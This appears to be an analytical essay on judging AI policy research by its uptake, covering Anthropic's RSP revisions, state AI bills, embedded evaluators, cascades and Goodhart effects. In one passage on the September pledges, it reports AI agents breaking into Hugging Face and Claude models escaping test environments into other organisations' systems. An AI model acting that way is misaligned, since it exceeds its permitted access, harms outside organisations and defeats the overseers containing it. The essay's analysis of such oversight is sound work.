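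Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models.

A further reason, more damaging to the original idea, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, declaring this could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. A policy meant to reveal danger could therefore lead a company to understate it.

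### The defence and the criticism

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, also helped METR with the framing and language of its 2023 proposal. He argues that a completely new kind of risk policy was bound to change dramatically. In his view, these policies were always meant to work mainly by leading to regulation, and once strong regulation looked unlikely, a company that paused alone would achieve little. His early writing on the policies had discussed exceptions for cases where competitors did not follow the rules. He accepts that many people thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

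The record partly supports him. METR's proposal had an exception, and Anthropic's first policy had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency". In the second version, Anthropic widened it to cover cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic stated the commitment in the opening lines and put the exception in a footnote.

Critics say Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company. They argue that a promise was never much of a commitment if managers can rewrite it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Some say people made career decisions because of the policy, though Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples. Private conversations are hard to verify, but the wording of version 2.2 of the policy alone shows that the critics' reading was reasonable.

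Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They value the Risk Reports and Roadmap, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. GovAI advises companies on these policies, so its researchers know them unusually well and may have some sympathy for the people who write them.

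Version 3.0 is less faithful to METR's list than version 2.2, because it dropped the pause that gave the limits their force. The rewrite may still have reduced decoupling. If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic would probably not have paused, the new text is closer to what the company would have done. An officer who looked only at the text would see a decline in safety, though practice may have hardly changed, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

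### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect. In the April revisions, Anthropic slightly strengthened the policy by making clear that it might pause even where the policy did not require it, and by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

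The July changes require Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. But Anthropic guarantees the complete report to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance would have seen it.

It also revised the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second test excludes progress that stays at its usual pace, even if it would have been far slower without AI doing the research. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue without speeding up. This may be correct, but the threshold also determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the main promises to delay apply. Anthropic decides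 whether a model has crossed it, so the company still has some of its old incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

### What a diluted version shows about the original

How closely a policy follows the original proposal affects what the officer can learn from both its adoption and its failure. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that METR's full proposal is sound, and a company adopts it without the pause and later releases a dangerous model. If the diluted policy would fail this way 80% of the time when the full proposal is sound and 90% of the time when it isn't, the failure lowers her estimate only to 47%. If the company had adopted the full proposal, it might have failed only 20% of the time if sound and still 90% of the time if not, and the same failure would have lowered her estimate to 18%.

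Adoption works similarly. Suppose she starts with a 30% estimate that a proposal is good, and that companies accept 20% of good proposals and 5% of poor ones when they must adopt every part. Full adoption would raise her estimate to 63%. If companies can drop the expensive parts, they might accept 60% of good proposals and 55% of poor ones, and adoption would raise her estimate only to 32%. Almost any company can accept a proposal without its expensive parts, so the number that do so is weak evidence of its merits.

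She can learn more by looking at the parts separately. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are some evidence that a written threshold can push a company to build protections it might otherwise have delayed. They are no evidence that a company would stop development, because Anthropic didn't have to stop to put them in place.

### The excuse of dilution

If a failed policy never counts against the proposal behind it, researchers can always say that the proposal was never really tried. People had a similar worry from the start. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 commentary, quotes Oliver Habryka complaining that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with the "platonic ideal" that METR's staff had in mind. Supporters could answer criticism of the actual policy by describing the ideal, then cite Anthropic's adoption as proof that the ideal was practical.

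The officer can test the excuse by checking whether the missing part was in the original proposal and whether its absence explains the failure. If a company never ran its evaluations, she learns little about whether evaluations work. But if it ran them and the results were ambiguous, the pause clause would not have helped, because the company would not have known when to use it. She should also look at what the researchers said when the diluted version appeared, since they can't easily disown it later if they listed it among their achievements.

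Dilution is sometimes a fault in the advice itself. Researchers who write for competing companies should expect them to remove expensive promises. Suppose one proposal would cut a risk by 50% if a company adopted it fully, but has only a 10% chance of surviving intact and would otherwise cut the risk by 5%. On average, it would cut the risk by 9.5%. A more modest proposal that would cut the risk by 20% if adopted fully, has a 70% chance of surviving intact and would otherwise also cut the risk by 5% would average 15.5%, which makes it better advice.

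In 2023 METR warned that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, that careful developers might fall behind careless ones, and that the science of evaluation was very new. It also worried about "lack of fidelity" in how people communicated what a policy needed to do. These warnings count in favour of the quality of its work. They also make it more credible to blame dilution for the missing pause than if METR had thought of that explanation only afterwards.

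The excuse is weaker for the incentive not to declare a threshold. METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify a company's conduct, but its basic design let developers write their own limits and run their own tests, and Anthropic kept that part. METR also hoped that third parties would improve the policies by comparing and criticizing them. Policies did improve in some respects, such as reporting, but the criticism did not stop companies from weakening other commitments.

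METR could have made a stricter proposal that required an independent body to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. This would have removed much of the incentive problem and made the proposal harder to dilute. But no such body existed in 2023, and far fewer companies would probably have signed up.

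## Who adopts an idea, and whether they judged it for themselves

A stricter version of METR's proposal would have attracted fewer companies, but each signature would have been better evidence that somebody had examined the idea and thought it sound. Companies look hard for faults in a proposal that would cost them money, while people who stand to gain from one may accept it after a quick look. A foundation officer should therefore find out what an adopter stood to gain or lose. If there were several adopters, she also needs to know whether each judged the idea for itself or some just followed the others.

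### Adopters who lose and adopters who gain

Under one possible proposal, AI companies would let outside inspectors test every model before release. The companies would lose time and some control, while firms that sell inspections would gain customers. The adoption rates below are invented, and the officer again starts by estimating a 30% chance that the proposal is good.

| Adopter | Good ideas it adopts | Poor ideas it adopts | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if it adopts | Estimate if it refuses |
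|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained by the idea | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% | 24% |
| Benefits from the idea | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% | 18% |

Support from an AI company would more than double her estimate, while support from an inspection firm would barely change it. Courts reason similarly when they give extra weight to statements people made against their own interests.

The reverse holds for refusals, which are stronger evidence when they come from those who would gain from the idea. AI companies refuse most good constraints as well as nearly all poor ones, so their opposition lowers her estimate only to 24%. An inspection firm would gain from compulsory inspections, so if it opposed them, she should consider whether it knew of a flaw.

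The ratio of 6 depends on the company bearing a cost and being more willing to bear it when the idea is good. A company that cared only about next year's profits would find a good safety rule just as expensive as a useless one, so it would be no more likely to support the good one. But companies can have reasons to prefer good rules. Their staff may worry about the danger, an accident at one company could hurt the whole industry, and a company that expects regulation anyway will want rules that work. Because of this last reason, support from a company that the rule would constrain is better evidence that the rule is workable than that it makes the public safer.

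### When the cost is smaller than it looks

A rule that constrains a company may constrain its rivals more. The usual name for this problem comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers supported the same bans because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later scholars have applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

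Yandle noticed that companies often want regulation. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that industry and labour ask regulators for "protection from competition, from technological change", and from losses. He traced the habit to thirteenth-century London weavers, who got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta.

Safety tests for AI could help large companies in this way, since a laboratory with thousands of employees can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up can. Compute thresholds reduce the problem by exempting small developers, but they don't remove it, because developers above a threshold also differ in how easily they can comply. A requirement to be able to shut down a model is much harder to meet for a company that publishes its models for anyone to download than for one that keeps them on its own servers.

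The Baptists may still be right, but the bootleggers' support adds little to the Baptists' evidence. Often the officer will not know whether a supporter is a Baptist or a bootlegger. If she thinks there is an even chance that a company secretly benefits from a rule, she should expect it to accept 55% of good proposals and 32.5% of poor ones. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.7, and the company's support raises her estimate to 42% instead of 72%.

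A company may also have little to lose by adopting a rule because it already does what the rule requires, can withdraw later, or gets something in return, such as goodwill from politicians after a scandal.

### Costly signals

CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* gives the officer a way to examine these costs. It draws on the study of international relations to explain how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. Anyone can make a promise, so observers should give more weight to actions that an insincere person would lose too much by taking. CSET describes a credible signal as one where the sender would suffer political, reputational or monetary losses for backing down.

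The report distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- **Tied hands.** The sender makes a public commitment that would be painful to break.
- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays in advance and can't get the money back.
- **Instalment costs.** The sender goes on paying for as long as it keeps its word.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays in advance but may recover the money later, for instance by selling a product that customers trust more.

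One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue and attention it could not recover, which is much better evidence of caution than a statement would have been.

CSET also warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the further questions of how hard it is for a company to signal good intent without acting on it, and how the signal's meaning changes once companies have an incentive to send it. A promise constrains a company only if breaking it harms the company. Anthropic was criticized but not fined when it withdrew most of its pause commitment.

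When a company spends a billion dollars on a safeguard, the cost matters to the officer because people usually check before spending that much. A costly signal like this is also evidence that the company is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and the safeguard might not work.

### What companies said about the state bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, which may be right, but a company that wanted no rules at all could have said the same. The bill would have been expensive for these companies, so we would expect them to oppose it whether it was good or bad.

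Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024, and legislators made many of them. They dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. His assessment is the best evidence of its kind from the debate, because the bill would still have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. But he was assessing the amended, less burdensome bill, and Anthropic had helped choose which parts to remove.

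Elon Musk also supported SB 1047, although it would have covered his company xAI. He had warned about AI for years, so he may well have meant it. But he was suing OpenAI, and xAI was trying to catch up with it, so a law that slowed the leaders would have suited him.

SB 53, which became law the following year, required much less. A large developer mainly has to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying that it would formalise practices that several companies already followed and would stop competitors from abandoning them. That explanation was candid and quite a good argument for the law, but it also means that the law required little change from Anthropic and bound its rivals, so the endorsement belongs nearer the second row of the officer's table than the first. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked the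 governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a similar agreement with the federal government.

New York completed its RAISE Act in 2026, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law when the governor signed it in December 2025, and both asked for a federal one. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the New York bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

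A donation is better evidence of what donors want than a welcoming statement, because they can't get the money back, but it doesn't show why they want it. A company that feared its own technology and one that wanted to restrict its rivals could both have given the $20 million.

### The September pledges

A harder test of companies' sincerity began in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day.

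Six days later, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier company to embed several evaluators, who would keep full editorial control. They also wanted no evaluator to have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depended on what the evaluator found.

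Many of the signatories would get work from such a scheme, so their enthusiasm for embedded evaluators is weak evidence that it is a good idea. The conditions are more persuasive, because they would shrink the evaluators' own market. What evaluators told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) is also more persuasive, because people who sell a service have little to gain by pointing out its limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

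By early December both companies had begun to carry out their pledges:

| Company | Evaluator | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access from October, with published risk assessments |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies are already business partners |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
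| OpenAI | METR | An assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second on monitoring planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic is closer to what it promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October and named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as another evaluator. The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since their partnership was announced in December 2025, which the open letter would rule out. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its partners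 may still prefer not to upset a client.

An earlier project gives some idea of how much the public will see. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said the project was separate from the September commitment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason for the redactions is good, but it would also justify hiding nearly anything interesting, so METR's right to say when redactions affected its conclusions matters a lot.

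OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, falls further short of its promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

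The terms include some real concessions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI can redact confidential information but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to a different and weaker promise.

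That promise was the White House accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in late September. They agreed to monitor their models, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee compliance. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Officials and companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, then minimum internal standards and a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. No deadline had passed when they met, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would comply.

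Nvidia's behaviour shows how little a signature on the accord means. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown would cost it a lot of money, but it still signed the accord along with everyone else. The officer learns mainly that signing required little of Nvidia.

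The September pledges are better evidence than that, but companies made them under pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and both companies needed to repair their reputations after the summer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its evaluators. Under such pressure, a company might accept a poor idea nearly as readily as a good one. The access that METR and Apollo have received is stronger evidence, because the companies gave up more by granting it than by making the pledges. A published report that embarrassed the company or delayed a model would be stronger still.

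### Why ten adoptions can be worth two

Altman's pledge came in response to Amodei's, so the officer can't treat the two as separate judgments of the idea. The problem gets worse with longer lists of adopters. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how a long line of sensible people can end up copying the first few. They called this an *informational cascade*. It begins when a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them, whatever that person's own information suggests.

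In a hypothetical case, ten governments decide one after another whether to adopt a proposal. Each initially thinks the proposal is equally likely to be good or poor, and makes its own assessment, which is right two-thirds of the time. Each also sees what earlier governments decided, but not their assessments.

1. The first government has only its own assessment. The assessment is favourable, so it adopts.
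2. The second infers that the first assessment was favourable. Its own is favourable too, so it adopts. If its own had been unfavourable, the two would have cancelled out, and in this version it would have followed its own and refused.
3. The third infers two favourable assessments. Even if its own is unfavourable, it is outnumbered two to one, so it adopts either way.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted regardless and learns nothing from its decision. It is in exactly the same position as the third was, so it also adopts either way, and so do the other six.

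Every government in this example behaves rationally, yet only the first two adoptions provide any evidence of the proposal's quality. Each favourable assessment is twice as likely for a good proposal as for a poor one, so the two adoptions together have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the officer's estimate from 30% to 63%. If all ten governments had adopted the proposal based on their own assessments, the ratio would have been 1,024 and her estimate would have risen above 99%.

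With assessments this reliable, about one poor proposal in five would eventually start a cascade of adoptions. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues say in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, their survey of the research since 1992, that cascades can block learning completely because people who copy others stop revealing what they know.

Cascades are also fragile. In the example, one published critique as reliable as a single government's assessment would be enough to break the cascade, however many governments had joined it. The next government with an unfavourable assessment would have two pieces of evidence on each side, so it would follow its own assessment and refuse. Long agreement can therefore collapse quickly without overwhelming new evidence.

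Real governments don't decide in a strict sequence, and they can read each other's reasons. If every adopter publishes a serious assessment, little information is lost in a cascade, because later adopters can weigh the assessments themselves. So the officer should look for those documents before she counts governments. A country adds a judgment if its impact assessment works through the costs, considers alternatives and reaches the same answer, but it may add none if its assessment cites the other countries' laws.

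### Learning, imitation and the 10^26 figure

Political scientists who study how policies spread make a similar distinction. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden examined the spread of anti-smoking rules among 675 American cities. They distinguish learning, where a city looks at what a policy did elsewhere, from imitation, where it copies a city it wants to resemble. Cities may also adopt a policy to compete with their neighbours, or because a higher level of government pushes them. Shipan and Volden found signs of all four mechanisms. Larger cities were better at learning and less prone to imitation, perhaps because they have more staff to study the results.

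A government can learn from another's policy only once that policy has produced results. Volden found that American states tended to copy children's health insurance programmes from states that had managed to insure more poor children. This kind of adoption is good evidence of a policy's quality, because the later state has seen the policy work.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold spread before any government could have known how well it worked. President Biden's order used it in October 2023, and California legislators put it into SB 1047 less than four months later. They made one change, adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. When the governor vetoed the bill, he objected that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

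In a June 2025 report, an expert group convened by California's governor compared thresholds based on compute with others based on risk, effects or the size of the developer. It judged compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but best used together with other measures. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, counted the compute used for later changes to a model as well as the original training run, and reserved its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These changes addressed criticisms of the earlier rules. They are fairly good evidence that somebody in California thought about how a threshold should work, but much weaker evidence that anybody compared 10^26 with, say, 3 × 10^25.

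New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented her state's final law as building on California's and creating a common benchmark. Having a common benchmark is a good reason to copy California's number, because developers can follow one rule more easily than two, but it is not evidence that the number is right.

The four American texts that use 10^26 reflect perhaps two separate judgments in favour of compute thresholds and at most one in favour of that number. A study for the European Commission's research centre also recommended 10^26. The Commission has not acted on it, but the study is better evidence for the number than another state law would be, because its researchers estimated how many models the threshold would cover.

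### Funders as adopters

Funding more of a researcher's work is also a way of adopting it, and some funders read unusually carefully. They employ specialists, ask for drafts, call referees and compare each proposal with others they reject. A ministry looking for material for a speech does none of this. A grant from a foundation that reads applications closely and rejects nine out of ten could be better evidence of quality than a policy citation.

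In AI strategy research, however, the careful readers and the authors often know each other and think alike. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided $55 million to start CSET in 2019. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and as part of the arrangement Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047.

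In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal departments, including Defense and Homeland Security. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI.

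Critics told Politico that this network had pushed distant and speculative dangers up the agenda at the expense of harms AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the White House, questioned how much evidence supported the more extreme claims. Others made the bootlegger argument, suspecting that rules such as licensing would entrench leading companies with ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the fellowship is independent and does not promote particular policies. Horizon says its funders do not choose the fellows or decide where they work.

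Both sides could be right about the facts. A fellow can act with complete independence and still share her funder's assumptions, because people who worry about advanced AI are more likely to apply. Researchers may have held their views long before anyone paid them, and a foundation tends to support people whose arguments it finds convincing. The same conclusion can therefore appear in the grant, the report and the briefing to a senator without anyone having paid for it.

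This affects some kinds of error more than others. Suppose three people in the network review a report, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting a mistake in its arithmetic. The chance that all three miss it is 12.5%, so their approval is quite reassuring about the arithmetic. But if the report assumes that AI will soon be able to do most research, and all three reviewers already believed that, their approvals are no better evidence for the assumption than a single approval would be, and may be no evidence at all.

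The officer works for a foundation, so she may belong to the same network as the authors she is judging. She could ask for a review from someone who doubts the report's main assumption and shares no funder with its authors. If that person recommended the report after reading it, the recommendation would be stronger evidence of the report's quality than a second grant from Coefficient Giving, even a much larger one.

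## What happens when funders pay for measured influence

When a foundation officer uses uptake to decide which grants to renew, grantees who know that she counts policy citations and adopted proposals have a reason to pursue both. The counts may then become a less reliable measure of the quality of their work. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a measure loses value once people can gain from a high score. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

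The effect doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose decision-makers adopt 20% of good reports and 10% of poor ones, and the officer's foundation then starts paying for adoption. Every grantee gives more briefings, which raises both rates by ten percentage points, to 30% and 20%. Adoption becomes weaker evidence of quality, even though good and poor reports gained equally. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, so an adoption now raises the officer's estimate that a report is good from 30% to 39%, rather than to 46% as before.

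### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional effects come from noise in the measure. An organisation with a very high influence score has probably done good work, but it has probably also been lucky, so its quality is usually less exceptional than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Citation counts contain plenty of noise. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025) covers 110 articles from a British research unit on maternal and newborn health. Fourteen of the policy documents that Overton found mentioned the unit's work only in lists of excluded evidence.

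The size of the effect is easy to calculate if influence and quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of, say, 0.3:

*expected quality = correlation × influence*

Influence and quality are both measured in standard deviations from the average. An organisation two standard deviations above average in influence has an expected quality of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 standard deviations above average. About 2% of organisations are more influential, but about 27% exceed that level of quality. The organisation has a 26% chance of being below average in quality. If the officer counts the best 30% of organisations as good, it has a 53% chance of being among them.

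*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both are right, since the officer can lower her expectation from 2 to 0.6 but can't tell from the score which influential organisations were merely lucky.

Extremal effects occur when a relationship that holds among ordinary organisations breaks down among unusual ones. Researchers who brief officials a few times a year may do better work than those who never do, because they learn which questions matter. But researchers who give three briefings a week have little time left for research. A funder who had seen only the first two groups might conclude that more briefings are always better.

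Citations also don't follow a bell curve. Most of the maternal health articles had no policy citations, while the most cited had 25. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem is mild when errors in a measure are normally distributed. If huge errors are much more common than huge differences in quality, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top scorers. This is a mathematical result, not a finding about think tanks, but it is a reason to be wary of whoever comes first in a ranking.

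In a causal Goodhart effect, the funder's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose officials cite careful reports more because they trust them. A funder who wants more careful reports notices the pattern and pays for a press officer at every grantee. Citations rise, but the grantees don't check their work any more carefully, and the citation count now partly measures how good their press officers are.

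Adversarial effects arise when grantees pursue their own goals, such as winning the next grant. They might split one report into five, or cite their own papers in a policy brief. Some researchers claim to have influenced a decision because they were in the room when a policymaker made it, according to *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, Bressan and Hoxtell's 2023 study of how think tanks measure their impact. Manheim and Garrabrant call some of these cases cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Gaming is harder to correct for than luck, because grantees can change their tactics when the officer changes her formula.

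### How rewards for influence can reduce rigour

Even a researcher who would never exaggerate has limited time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when an employer pays someone to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They used proposals to pay teachers according to test results as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics feared teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

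In AI strategy research, the two tasks could be checking a report and promoting it. A funder can count citations but can't easily see how carefully somebody tested the assumptions. A simple contract that rewards influence would be:

*pay = fixed salary + bonus rate × measured influence*

The researcher decides how to divide her time between promotion and checking. In the main version of the model, she finds an hour of either task equally burdensome. Only promotion earns a bonus, so if she cared only about money and effort, she would stop checking altogether, however small the bonus.

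Suppose she has 40 weeks, and the report's value to the funder is the number of weeks she spends checking it multiplied by the number she spends promoting it. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she may as well do what the funder wants and spend 20 weeks on each, for a value of 400. If a bonus makes her move ten weeks from checking to promotion, the value falls to 300. If she moves all 20, it falls to zero, because spreading an unchecked report benefits nobody.

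Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well and people respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it for time. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Many AI strategy researchers probably will, because they tend to care about the subject.

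Kareem Makhlouf, chief of staff at the New Lines Institute in Washington, describes a similar shift in On Think Tanks' *The drive to impact starts downstream* (2026). Think tank analysts used to concentrate on their subjects, he writes, but they increasingly manage relationships, negotiate contracts and raise money as well. Before his institute commissions a report, it identifies policymakers and asks how likely they are to support the work. After publication, it tries to "check as many boxes as we can", from media exclusives to new legislation. Makhlouf thinks analysts need these skills now and doesn't say that their research has suffered. But an institute that starts with receptive policymakers could easily pass over a question whose answer none of them would welcome.

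### What British universities did

British universities have had a financial reason to demonstrate influence since 2014, when the Research Excellence Framework (REF) began to grade impact case studies. These counted for 20% of a university's score that year and 25% in 2021, according to HEPI's *What makes a good REF impact case study?*. The higher education website Wonkhe puts the public funding that depends on REF results at about £2 billion a year, so impact probably determines about £500 million of it. Under the 2014 rules, work with the top grade earned four times as much as work one grade lower, and anything below that earned nothing.

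The rules also tied the number of case studies to the number of staff. In 2014 a department that entered fewer than 15 full-time-equivalent staff needed two case studies, and larger departments needed another for every ten additional staff or part of ten. A department with 26 researchers, three excellent case studies and a weak fourth could therefore avoid submitting the weak one by leaving out two researchers.

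Many departments seem to have done this. Kerridge reports in *Peaks in submission sizes suggest rule changes did not stop institutional gaming* that a quarter of the 2014 submissions were less than one person short of needing another case study. Ten times as many submissions were just below a threshold as just above one. In 2021, universities had to enter all eligible staff, which should have stopped the practice. But 81 submissions had between 19 and 20 staff, and only 15 had between 20 and 21, where a third case study became compulsory. Across all the thresholds he examined, submissions were still more than seven times as likely to be just below as just above.

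It is hard to think of another reason for departments to cluster at exactly these sizes, so the clustering is strong evidence that universities responded to the rule. It doesn't show how they responded, or that anyone's research got worse. Kerridge fears that some people lost the research part of their contracts or had to cut their hours, though he says universities may also have hired people to bring a department up to just below a threshold.

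Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues (2021) asked about research more directly in *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers*. In their national survey, with 2,934 responses, researchers rated the REF's influence on their research community from −3 (greatly decreased) to +3 (greatly increased).

| Aspect of research | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Game playing | +1.95 |
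| Public relevance | +0.54 |
| Quality | +0.21 |
| Integrity | −0.23 |
| Authenticity (reflecting researchers' own interests) | −0.75 |
| Novelty | −0.79 |

More than 85% of respondents thought the REF had increased game playing, including tactical recruitment and exaggerated claims of impact. Yet most said it had not influenced their own research. They may have noticed other people's compromises more easily than their own, or repeated complaints they had heard. The questions also covered the whole REF, so impact case studies may explain only part of the ratings. Some focus group participants did blame impact specifically, saying that it had become a target and favoured short-term, applied research over riskier ideas.

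Other participants defended it, saying that impact case studies had made universities value socially useful research and had encouraged researchers to involve potential users of their work early. In a separate survey at four universities, Manville and colleagues asked researchers in 2018 and 2020 whether the REF had affected engagement with policymakers. The average rating was about +1 both times.

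Some evidence also suggests that the research behind the case studies was good. UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies* found that most of it had more academic citations than the global average for its field. In medicine and the life sciences, 9.7% of the papers were highly cited, compared with 1% worldwide. Universities chose which cases to submit, so they could pick ones with impressive papers. But the REF requires excellent research behind each case study, and a funder of think tanks could set a similar condition.

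Walcott reports in *Results highlight progress in linking research to society* that by 2021 more than half of the case studies received the top grade, and 93 universities scored higher for impact than for their research papers. Universities may have become more useful to society or just better at writing case studies. The top grade is also less informative about any one case study when more than half receive it.

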